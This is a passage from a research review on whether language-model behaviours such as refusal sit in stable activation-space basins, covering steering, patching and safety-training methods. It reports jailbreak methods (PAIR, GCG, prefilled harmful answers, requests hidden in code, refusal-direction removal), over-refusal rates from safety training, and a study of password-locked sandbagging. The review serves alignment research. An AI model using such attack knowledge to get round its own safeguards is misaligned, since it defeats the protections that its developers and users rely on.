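The map of GPT-OSS-20B could still help test the basin account. Harmful and safe cells lie next to each other in many places, so a small change in a prompt's framing can flip the outcome. Researchers could test whether the edges between these cells correspond to boundaries inside the model by recording its activations for prompts on both sides of an edge, and comparing them with activations for equally large prompt changes that don't flip the outcome.

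## Studies of whole responses and conversations

When a model generates text, each token it produces is added to its input, and the same weights then compute the next token. This feedback makes generation closer to a true dynamical system than a single forward pass is, so the terms "attractor" and "basin" apply to it more literally.

The state of this process has two parts: the text so far and the key-value cache. The cache holds the keys and values that attention computed for earlier tokens, which saves the model from computing them again. If xₜ is the latest token and Cₜ is the cache for the tokens before it, one step is

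xₜ₊₁ ~ P( · | xₜ, Cₜ)

Cₜ₊₁ = Cₜ plus the keys and values of xₜ

The model has no other memory. It adds entries to the cache but never revises old ones. In normal use, running the same model on the same text gives the same cache, apart from rounding. The cache can differ from the one the text would produce only when an experimenter has steered or patched the model.

This feedback makes persistence hard to interpret. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) contrasts the activations of a prompt, which the model computes from a fixed text, with those of generated tokens, which depend more and more on what the model has already written. A refusal that continues after its cause is gone may therefore reflect a basin or only the influence of the model's own earlier text. Steering a single token, as Finlayson and colleagues did, can't distinguish between these explanations.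 In *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026), brief steering at the start of a response still affected the format of the final answer after a stretch of reasoning, but the experiments also can't show whether a lasting internal state or the written tokens carried the effect.

*Leverage Is Not Reach* (2026) includes the missing control for output language. Pushing a single neuron made models switch languages, and after the push stopped, they stayed in the new language 83 to 100 per cent of the time. The researchers then gave an unpushed model an opening in the new language. It continued in that language on 11 of 12 prompts, compared with none of 12 when it got the original opening. They call this "in-context momentum, not bistability". The sample is small, but the difference is large, and it shows that text alone can keep a model in the new language. A second behaviour, which doesn't change the output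 language, mostly reverted when the push stopped.

### Does a false answer trap the model?

In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, Akarlar (2026) argued that false answers lie in basins that a model enters easily and rarely leaves. Akarlar sampled 20 continuations for each of 61 prompts from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model by current standards. On 27 of the prompts, at least two continuations were right and at least two were wrong. For example, "The capital of Myanmar is a city called" sometimes led to Naypyidaw, which is correct, and sometimes to Yangon.

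Right and wrong continuations of a prompt start from identical activations. On 23 of the 25 prompts analysed, the model's predictions in the two groups separated as soon as it had written one token. In the Myanmar example, the first token already commits the model to one city's name or the other's, which makes the early separation less surprising. Akarlar acknowledges that the first differing token changes the input to every later step.

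Akarlar then swapped activations between right and wrong runs of the same prompt, one layer at a time, at the step after the first token. Depending on the layer, activations from wrong runs made up to 87.5 per cent of right runs go wrong, while activations from right runs corrected at most 33.3 per cent of wrong runs. The averages over the 28 layers were 68.5 and 16.0 per cent.

The size of this gap is very uncertain. Each layer's percentage comes from 24 trials, three on each of eight prompts, and the headline figures are the highest of 28 such percentages. Akarlar also tested layer 20 at this step in several analyses, and the share of wrong runs corrected was 12.5, 20.8, 29.2 and 33.3 per cent (three to eight runs out of 24). The 87.5 per cent figure is also from layer 20, and another analysis of the same layer and step gave 58.3 per cent. The direction of the gap does hold, since even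 the least effective layer made 54.2 per cent of right runs go wrong.

But the gap can be explained without attractors. When Akarlar sampled new continuations with no patch, only 10.4 per cent were right. If a patch merely disrupts a run, so that the model in effect draws a fresh continuation, about a tenth of the disrupted runs would come out right and most of the others wrong, whatever the patch contained. Akarlar checked for this only in the correcting direction, where activations from unrelated prompts corrected 12.5 per cent of runs, about the same as no patch. The equivalent check in the other direction would be to put activations from unrelated prompts, or from other right runs, into right runs and count how many go wrong.

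Unequal distances from a threshold would also produce a gap. If right runs lie 1 unit above the threshold and wrong runs lie 3 units below it, a push of 2 units flips every right run and no wrong one. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) found a case like this when a model had to pick a number and any number was acceptable. Editing the model's activations before the answer changed its choice from 17 to 15. Both numbers begin with the same digit, so the researchers could keep the text fixed and swap only part of the cache. Moving cached activations from the unedited run into the edited one changed the answer back to 17. The opposite swap reduced the log-odds lead of 17 over 15 from 0.39 to 0.10, so the answer stayed 17.

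Breaking a computation is also generally easier than replacing its result. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), a model solved equations with a row of 100 dots between the question and its answer. The researchers inserted the dots' cached activations from one problem into another. This changed the answer in 34.7 per cent of 409 pairs, but the model gave the other problem's answer in only 6.4 per cent. Akarlar's correction must produce one particular answer, whereas a continuation can usually go wrong in many ways.

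Patching four steps in a row corrected 33.3 per cent of runs, compared with 12.5 per cent for one step, which Akarlar takes as a further sign of a deep basin. But corruption also rose, from 58.3 to 75.0 per cent, so longer interventions seem to work better in both directions. In a preliminary test, Akarlar removed a direction associated with false answers from the activations, and the signal reappeared within two or three steps. This looks more like a return to a basin, but the model could have rebuilt the signal from the false text, which was still in its context.

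The activations at the end of a prompt predicted how often its continuations would be false, with a correlation of 0.78 across all the prompts. The correlation was much weaker within each category. It was close to zero for the 22 prompts about invented things and slightly negative for the 14 with a false premise. For the 14 factual prompts it was 0.45, which could still be chance in so small a group. The activations seem mainly to reflect the kind of question being asked, which doesn't show that the prompt has already put the model in a basin.

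### Four criteria for an attractor in a loop

Kaplanski studied much longer processes, in which GPT-4o-mini repeatedly reads its own output, and set numerical criteria for calling one an attractor. The measurements use text embeddings, vectors from a separate model that represent what a text means, and not GPT-4o-mini's own activations. The criteria are:

1. A classifier can predict a run's final cluster from its state shortly before the end, with at least 70 per cent accuracy.
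2. Runs revisit earlier regions, or stay in one cluster, clearly more than in a control such as the same texts in shuffled order.
3. The amount of revisiting falls into the same broad band (low, middle or high) with at least two of three embedding models.
4. Runs stop spreading apart, collapse into nearly constant text, alternate between two states, or come back after leaving.

A loop that meets all four criteria counts as a strong attractor, and one that meets only three is "attractor-like". Only the fourth criterion concerns contraction or return, so a loop can be "attractor-like" without any sign of either.

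Three loops met the criteria, but only just on a stricter reading. In one the model kept continuing its text, in another it paraphrased the text, and in the third it summarised and negated it. A dialogue between a simulated user and an assistant, the loop most like a chat, passed at first but failed a stricter version of the first criterion. For kinds of prompt it had not seen, the classifier correctly predicted the final cluster from the tenth step 34 per cent of the time.

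Kaplanski also measured how much inserted text it takes to change where a loop ends up. In the loop where the model continues its text, the inserted passage came from a late stage of a different run, so it resembled the model's own writing. About 40 tokens were enough to make half of the runs end in a different cluster from their undisturbed partners. The estimates ranged from 36 to 52 tokens, but the 95 per cent interval runs from 8.5 to 242. Sampling alone, at 34.7 per cent, accounts for much of the apparent effect.

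| Tokens inserted | Ended in a different cluster | Increase over undisturbed runs | Jumped at once and ended in that new cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41.5% | 6.8 points | 3.5% |
| 50 | 51.0% | 16.3 points | 7.0% |
| 200 | 62.0% | 27.3 points | 13.0% |
| 400 | 67.0% | 32.3 points | 16.0% |

Content mattered as well as length. At 200 tokens, text from another run moved about 2.8 times as many runs as off-topic text or random words did.

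The largest insertions nearly test whether runs return to their original cluster after a disturbance ends. This loop kept only its last 12,000 characters, so the inserted passage had usually dropped out of the text before the final measurement. Of 200 runs that received 400 tokens, 69 changed cluster immediately. By the end, 32 of these were still in the new cluster, 24 had moved to a third, and only 13 (19 per cent) had returned to the original one. If the original cluster were a deep basin, most should have returned. However, the model's response to the passage stayed in the text longer than the passage itself, so the disturbance had not ended completely.

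The results depend heavily on how the loop stores its text. In the paraphrasing and negating loops, each output replaces everything before it, and nearly every run switched after even a short insertion. This reveals little about the model, because the inserted passage became the next state. Kaplanski therefore also let the model read the passage for one step but kept the model's own output as the next state. Switching then fell to between 12 and 32 per cent. The choice of method changed the switching rate by 60 to 80 percentage points in these loops, but by only 14 to 34 points in the loop that appends each output to the earlier text.

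### Small disturbances and the choice of a token

*Chaos in reason* studied the effects of disturbances much smaller than a passage of text. The team added tiny random vectors to the representation of a prompt in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that writes out its reasoning. The model always picked the most likely token, so sampling could not cause any difference.

Across the layers, the disturbances grew quickly at first, stayed about the same size through the middle of the network, and shrank again near the end. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini showed the same pattern. The late shrinking fits contraction, unlike the early growth. In the middle layers, the size of a disturbance was almost exactly proportional to its original size, with an exponent of 0.993. Any smooth network responds proportionally to a small enough disturbance, so this result doesn't show whether larger ones would meet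 a threshold.

From one token to the next, about 90 per cent of pairs of runs followed the same pattern. The disturbed and undisturbed runs first wrote identical text, and the distance between their activations sometimes shrank. Then the runs picked different tokens, and the distance jumped. The team interprets the jump as a sign of chaos.

The stretch of identical text suggests a source of stability that doesn't require a basin in activation space. Always picking the most likely token is a form of rounding. If the top token leads the next one by 2 in log-odds, a disturbance that changes the lead by less than 2 doesn't change the text. The disturbance remains only in the cache, where it can still affect later tokens. Rounding gives less protection when models sample at random, because a small change in the probabilities occasionally changes the token.

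The team tested the role of the cache by limiting how many recent tokens the model could attend to. When each token attended only to itself, the runs never diverged, and with very short windows they diverged almost at once. With windows of intermediate length, identical text replaced the disturbed prompt in the window before any token differed between the runs. This removed the disturbance, and the runs never diverged. With long windows, the model could still attend to the prompt, and the runs eventually diverged.

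A model can keep its behaviour when its wording diverges like this, but the distances are evidence against the idea that the network damps every small disturbance as it generates text.

### Fractal basins in models that reason without words

Some models have attractors in the full sense. In *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning*, Lai, Bao and colleagues (2026) studied models that solve Sudoku puzzles, mazes and similar tasks by repeatedly applying the same layers to an internal state. The solution is a fixed point, a state that the layers leave unchanged. The starting state is usually random, so the team could vary it while keeping the puzzle the same, and record how many repetitions the model needed.

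On hard puzzles, maps of how long each starting state took to reach the solution formed fractals, patterns that look similarly intricate at every magnification. Almost identical starting states could take very different times to reach it. Lai and colleagues trace this to saddle points, which draw states in along some directions and push them away along others. The saddles corresponded to nearly correct answers, such as a Sudoku grid with a repeated digit or a dead end in a maze. In a successful run every starting state eventually reaches the solution, so the fractal regions differ in how long the model takes to get there.

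The team also trained a small model to solve systems of equations. Early in training, the model had many attractors, each with a smooth basin, and most were wrong answers. After about 150,000 training steps, the wrong answers turned into saddles and lost their basins, which allowed the model to begin finding the right solution.

Unlike ordinary chatbots, these models use the same weights at every repetition, have a state of fixed size, can run until that state settles, and write no text in between. This removes the confound of written text, but it also means that the result can't simply be applied to refusals or personas. The result is still a reason for caution about short experiments, because a run can linger near a saddle for a long time before it leaves, and someone who stopped watching too early would mistake the saddle for an attractor.

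### Keeping the text and resetting the activations

Experimenters can separate the effects of text and activations by combining the text from one run with a cache computed under different conditions. For example, if steering has made a model refuse, they can keep the text of the refusal, recompute the cache without steering, and check whether the model continues to refuse. They can also do the reverse, taking text written without steering and computing its cache with steering.

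| | Cache computed with steering | Cache computed without steering |
|---|---|---|
| Text written with steering | Both effects | Effect of the text alone |
| Text written without steering | Effect of the activations alone | Neither |

Steering has to be off in all four cases when the model gives the answer that counts.

Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, carried out this experiment for choices instead of refusals. They built a steering vector from passages about pleasant and unpleasant states and told a model that it was visiting two zones with meaningless names, six times each. The model described each visit, and they steered it only while it was in one of the zones. Afterwards they switched steering off and asked which zone it would continue in. They measured the preference as

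m = log p(steered zone) − log p(other zone)

With the original text and a recomputed cache, m rose with the strength of the earlier steering, so the words alone affected the choice. With the original cache, m generally rose more steeply, and the difference is the contribution of the cached activations. Berg and Kaiser found a similar contribution when the model had written all its descriptions without steering and they steered it only while building the cache. The effect was robust in five of the seven models, which had 8 to 32 billion parameters, and random vectors of the same length had much smaller effects. Computing the cache with negative steering could reverse a preference that the text supported.

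Self-conditioning through text therefore doesn't fully explain the result, at least for this kind of choice. But a basin isn't needed to explain it either. Cached activations last because the model stores them, so nothing has to pull them back into place. The preference also changed in proportion to the steering, without a jump at a threshold.

Nobody seems to have run the full experiment on refusal or persona. *Beyond a Single Direction* tests one condition for refusal, in which a model is given compliant reasoning that it wrote under steering, but with the steering now switched off. The reverse condition, which pairs ordinary text with steered activations, would be at least as informative. If the steered activations made the model refuse a harmless request, the text could not explain the refusal.

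### Raising a push and lowering it again

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* that whether a model behaves safely in a conversation depends on everything said so far, not only on the latest prompt. A test for hysteresis would show what form this dependence takes. The experimenter asks a similar harmful question on every turn, steers the model away from refusal a little more each time until it complies, and then reduces the steering step by step. If refusal and compliance are two separate basins, the model should start complying at a higher steering strength than the strength at which it returns to refusing.

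The model's own replies could also produce that result. Suppose it complies whenever

h + 2y > 5

where h is the steering strength, and y is 1 if its last reply complied and −1 if it refused. On the way up, the model switches once h passes 7. On the way down, it goes on complying until h drops to 3. Between 3 and 7 its behaviour depends on its history, although the only memory in this example is one written reply.

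To find out where the memory is stored, the experimenter would run the test twice more, once with the same neutral replies in place of the model's own and once with the cache recomputed without steering before each turn. A gap between the two switching points that remains with the neutral replies but disappears with the recomputed cache must come from stored activations. If the effects of text and steering add together, as Bigelow and colleagues propose, the model should switch at the same steering strength whether that strength is rising or falling, as long as the context is the same. Their formula predicted how many examples in a prompt would flip a behaviour at each steering strength, with correlations of 0.91 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.97 in Gemma 2 9B. They didn't compare raising the steering strength with lowering it.

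This test doesn't seem to have been done for refusal or persona either. *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) measured hysteresis, as the area between the falling and recovering parts of a curve, but the curve tracked an emotional state that the designers had added to the agent as a separate variable. The version without that variable showed no hysteresis, by construction, so the result isn't evidence for or against memory in the language model itself.

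In a simpler version of the test, the experimenter adds a vector to the activation at one layer and subtracts it at a later layer in the same forward pass. If the vector had moved the activation into another basin, the new behaviour should remain after the subtraction. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports this test with 14 steering vectors for word tasks in a Qwen and a Llama model. In every case, subtracting the vector removed its specific effect on the answer, unless the subtraction came late in the network, around layers 18 to 25.

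## Training experiments that try to make activations harder to displace

Training allows a stronger test than patching or steering because it changes the model's weights. If basins make a behaviour robust, then training a model to keep refusing when its activations are disturbed should widen the basin around refusal. The model should then also keep refusing when a user rewords the request. Researchers have tested the prediction about rewording many times, mainly because they wanted safer models, but they have rarely measured the activations before and after training.

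### Latent adversarial training

Adversarial training looks for inputs that make a model fail and then trains the model on them. Latent adversarial training looks for disturbances to the activations instead. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, used it against failures that developers had not yet found. Each training step has an inner search and an outer update:

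1. Run the model on a prompt up to a chosen layer.
2. Search for the disturbance δ, no longer than a limit ε, that does most to make the model fail. The search follows the gradient for several steps and shortens δ whenever it exceeds the limit.
3. Leave δ in place and update the weights so that the model gives the desired answer anyway.
4. Repeat with new prompts and a new search, since the old disturbances may no longer work on the new weights.

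As a formula, this is

min_θ Σᵢ max_{‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε} L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ)

where f stands for the layers before the disturbance, g for those after it, θ for the weights of both, and L for the loss, which is high when the desired answer yᵢ is unlikely.

The search can reach activations that no prompt would produce. Casper and colleagues see this as an advantage, because it may expose failures that a search through text would miss. But some of the robustness may be to activations that no user could cause. As a control, they trained with random disturbances of the same length. In image classification, the latent method gave all the best trade-offs between ordinary accuracy and robustness. In text classification, its advantage over disturbing the input embeddings was only about 1 per cent. When they planted hidden triggers for bad behaviour in a language model, some training settings made the triggers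 more effective.

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) searched during training for disturbances that push the model towards a specific harmful answer. They disturbed the prompt's input embeddings and its activations at four evenly spaced layers. An attack called PAIR, in which a second model keeps rewriting the request, succeeded against Llama 3 8B 9 per cent of the time before training, 14 per cent after training on refusals alone and 3 per cent after the full method. For attacks that write the start of a harmful answer for the model, the success rates were 49, 14 and 7 per cent. The full method lowered accuracy on MMLU from 63.8 to 61.3 per cent. These results suggest that disturbing activations in training can protect against changes in wording, as the basin account predicts.

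### A larger margin predicts the same improvement

The threshold account predicts this too. Suppose the log-odds of refusal are s, and a push changes them by at most g for each unit of its length. The worst disturbance then lowers them by gε, so for each harmful prompt the training minimises

log(1 + e^−(s − gε))

Training can reduce this loss by raising s, lowering g, or making later layers remove part of the push. In the example below, s starts at 3, g starts at 1, and the push has length 2.

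| What training changes | Log-odds without the push | Log-odds after the push | Chance of refusal after the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 1 | 73% |
| Larger margin | 5 | 3 | 95% |
| Output half as sensitive | 3 | 2 | 88% |
| Later layers remove half the push | 3 | 2 | 88% |

Every change makes refusal more robust, but only the last involves contraction. The last change gives exactly the same outputs as the one above it, so attack success rates can't show which of the two occurred.

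### Removing the refusal direction during training

Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, replaced the inner search with a shortcut. They found that four kinds of jailbreak all tended to move activations against the refusal direction. Resetting the component along that direction to its average for undisguised harmful requests stopped most of the attacks from working. Their method therefore removes this component from harmful prompts during part of the training, and the model must learn to refuse without it:

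loss = −p · log P(refusal | H − R) − (1 − p) · log P(refusal | H)

H stands for the prompt's activations, R for the refusal component and p for how often the training removes that component. A further term rewards helpful answers to harmless requests. Because the refusal direction moves as the weights change, the team recomputed it every four steps.

The table shows their results for Llama 3 8B. GCG is an attack that searches for a string of odd-looking tokens to add to the request, and XSTest is a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous.

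| Extra training | GCG succeeds | PAIR succeeds | Removing the refusal direction succeeds | XSTest prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1% | 29.9% | 53.3% | 97.2% |
| Refusals only | 28.3% | 29.1% | 50.8% | 96.4% |
| Latent adversarial | 9.1% | 20.7% | 45.0% | 98.0% |
| Refusal direction removed | 13.3% | 11.5% | 10.4% | 97.6% |

Training on refusals alone gave almost no protection against these attacks, so the disturbances matter. But the protection depends on their direction. Latent adversarial training helped a lot against GCG and very little against removal of the refusal direction, which is hard to reconcile with a basin that had widened in every direction. The small increase in over-refusal may partly reflect the training data, which included 150 other XSTest prompts. Some GCG attacks still worked on the trained model, often by getting it to answer in another language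 or in slang.

Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, compared the geometry of Llama 2 7B with and without latent adversarial training. They took the differences between activations for paired harmful and harmless instructions. The two main directions accounted for about 54 per cent of the variation in these differences in the original model and 74 per cent in the trained one, although the researchers had expected training to spread refusal over more directions. When they removed each model's own refusal direction, the original still refused 20.4 per cent of harmful requests and the trained one 16.9 per cent, a difference that could be chance. A model trained with disturbed embeddings refused 38.1 per cent, although its geometry had changed less. These measurements describe how refusal is arranged in activation space,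 but not how wide its region is or whether disturbances shrink.

Adversarial training may still simplify activations in a way that matters for error correction. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) reports that adversarial training reduced the number of active sparse autoencoder features in GPT-2 Small. According to the theory of superposition, fewer active features mean less interference. However, the study didn't involve refusal.

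### Circuit breakers change where harmful activations lead

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, took a different approach called representation rerouting. They don't train the model to return to a refusal. They train it so that activations that used to produce harmful text no longer do. For harmful examples, the loss is

max(0, cos(h_old, h_new))

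where h_old is the original model's activation and h_new the trained model's. This loss reaches zero once the two are at right angles. A second loss keeps activations for harmless text, and for existing refusals, close to their old values.

After training, the average rate at which Llama 3 8B complied with harmful requests across ten test settings fell from 38.1 to 3.8 per cent, while its score for following instructions hardly changed. When Zou and colleagues supplied the opening of a harmful answer, the trained model's activations turned sharply away from the original model's from layer 10 onwards, while the model was still reading that opening. This change in direction doesn't show that the activations were drawn to an attractor. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, activations at right angles to one vector can still point anywhere within the other 4,095, and the new activations often led to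 incoherent text.

A control in the same study supports a simpler explanation. The team left the original model unchanged and trained a linear probe to stop the answer whenever an activation looked harmful. Over five of the test settings, harmful compliance averaged 32.6 per cent without protection, 9.0 per cent with the probe and 3.1 per cent with rerouting. The probe, which only applies a threshold to a linear score, thus achieved 80 per cent of rerouting's reduction with the same rate of false refusals. The attackers did not know about the probe, so these results may overstate its effectiveness.

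In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn (2024) changed a few details of an attack on the input embeddings, and the attack then succeeded against the protected models 100 per cent of the time. It can use embeddings that no text produces, so the result is better evidence about the models' internal robustness than about what a user could do.

*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports something closer to a return after displacement. The experiment used models trained to answer questions badly unless the prompt contained a password. A fixed edit to the activations recovered 99 per cent of the hidden ability without the password, but after representation rerouting the same edit recovered none of it. The paper attributes this to the rerouting acting again on every forward pass and breaking the edit downstream. But it also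 reports that rerouting destroyed the linear contrast on which the edit relied, so the edit may have failed because it pointed in the wrong direction. The training also built the mechanism on purpose, so the result is no evidence that ordinary models have one.

### Wider refusal regions can swallow harmless prompts

If each activation leads either to refusal or to compliance, enlarging the region for refusal shrinks the region for compliance. This does little harm if no harmless prompts produce activations in the added part. Otherwise the model refuses those prompts, so it becomes less useful as it becomes more robust.

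Several evaluations found that such training makes models refuse more harmless prompts. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), Llama 2 7B answered 72 per cent of 50 prompts from XSTest, a test of over-refusal, before extra training, 30 per cent after training on refusals and 20 per cent after adversarial training on embeddings. In *X-Boundary*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) retrained Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers on conversations in which the user works towards a harmful request over several turns. The success rate of one such attack fell from 58.5 to 16.5 per cent, but refusals of harmless borderline prompts on OR-Bench rose from 8 to 36 per cent. The activations for some of these prompts were mixed in with those for harmful ones. When the team added a loss that pushed the two groups apart, over-refusal went back to 8 per cent and the attack succeeded just as rarely.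 Separating the groups moves both further from the boundary between them, which helps whether or not the activations sit in basins.

Adversarial training can also cover too narrow a range of prompts. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) point out that adversarially trained models still fail when a request is translated or put in the past tense, so they generated more varied training prompts. In *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead varied the disturbances to activations, searching for many directions that each change later activations strongly and in a different way. The table gives their comparison for Llama 3 8B. The harm score comes from an automatic judge, and lower is safer. The first column averages seven attacks, including CodeChameleon, which hides the request in code.

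| Extra training | Average harm | Harm, CodeChameleon | Harmless OR-Bench prompts refused | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7 | 22.3 | 10.0% | 63.9% |
| Targeted latent adversarial | 6.6 | 19.2 | 38.4% | 61.9% |
| Refusal direction removed | 7.2 | 18.7 | 29.9% | 61.5% |
| Varied prompts | 6.3 | 19.0 | 27.4% | 63.0% |
| Varied disturbances | 4.2 | 8.3 | 19.5% | 63.1% |

Every method cut the average harm by at least half, but also at least roughly doubled over-refusal. The older methods barely helped against requests hidden in code. In a separate test on Qwen2.5 7B, training with the 64 most dissimilar directions worked as well as training with all 512, and better than training with one. Training seems to build robustness direction by direction, which could widen either a basin or the margins to several separate thresholds.

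### Training reworded prompts to share activations

Consistency training tests the link between activations and wording more directly. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, took prompts in a clean version and in a version wrapped in misleading text. One method trained the model to give its clean answer to the wrapped prompt. The other trained the activations to match, by minimising

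‖h_new(wrapped) − h_old(clean)‖²

averaged over the layers and over the tokens at the end that both prompts share.

Matching activations worked less well against jailbreaks than training on outputs, which suggests that close activations are not what keeps behaviour stable. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, jailbreaks succeeded 38.1 per cent of the time after activation training and 5.7 per cent after output training, though the output-trained model also answered fewer harmless prompts (75.5 against 88.3 per cent). The team also trained Gemma 3 4B not to give in to a user's wrong opinion. Both methods made models less prone to this flattery, but output training pushed Gemma's activations for clean and wrapped prompts further apart, so a model's behaviour can become more consistent while its activations become less so.

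Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, found a different ranking on five models that reason before answering. They trained an attacker separately against each model. It succeeded against the unprotected models almost every time, but nearly always failed against three of the five after activation training. Output training protected the models less reliably. Activation training lowered accuracy on MMLU by a few points.

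The activations of the trained models fit well with the explanation that training increased the margin. Training shifted the activations at the start of the model's turn by a roughly constant vector. In Qwen3-8B, adding this vector to the original model made it refuse jailbreaks, and subtracting it from the trained model made it comply. Both interventions had little effect at strength 1, but by strength 10 the two models had almost swapped behaviours. A shift along one direction would be expected if training moved prompts further past a threshold.

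One result looks more like resistance to displacement. Shah and colleagues gave the trained models reasoning, written by the original model, that concluded in favour of complying with a harmful request. Models with output training often complied, while those with activation training still refused. If self-conditioning on the text alone determined the behaviour, both kinds of model should have complied. But the refusals could also be due to the stored activations from before the reasoning, where the training had placed the shift.

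None of these studies measured the width of activation plateaus around harmful requests before and after training, or how much of a fixed disturbance remains in later layers. Repeating the interpolation and injection experiments on a model and its adversarially trained copy would provide both measurements, and many of the trained models are already public.

### Basins in the space of weights

Other research uses "basin" to describe a region of a model's weights rather than its activations. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025), published at ICLR in 2026 as *Exploring the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues evaluated a model at θ + αδ, where θ is the full set of weights, δ is a direction and α is the distance moved. In random directions, scores for knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety stayed the same up to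 some distance and then collapsed. The flat region was larger in bigger models.

Chen, Wei and colleagues argue that fine-tuning on harmless data preserves a model's earlier abilities as long as its weights stay inside a basin. Ten steps of fine-tuning on harmful data moved the weights of Qwen2.5 7B in a much worse direction, and the model's safety collapsed while its other abilities survived. Weights don't change during a conversation, so a basin of this kind can't pull a disturbed activation back.

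The evidence has some of the same weaknesses as the evidence for activation plateaus. The scores count each answer as right or wrong, and the landscape became smooth when the team used probabilities instead. Every ability also collapsed almost at once along the worst directions.

There is one mathematical link between the two kinds of robustness. If W is the matrix that turns an input x into the model's first vectors, a change Δ to the matrix can have the same effect as a change δ to the input:

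(W + Δ)x = W(x + δ)

A model that withstood every small change to these weights would therefore withstand the matching changes to its input. The flat regions that Chen, Wei and colleagues found don't guarantee this, because they don't include the worst directions.
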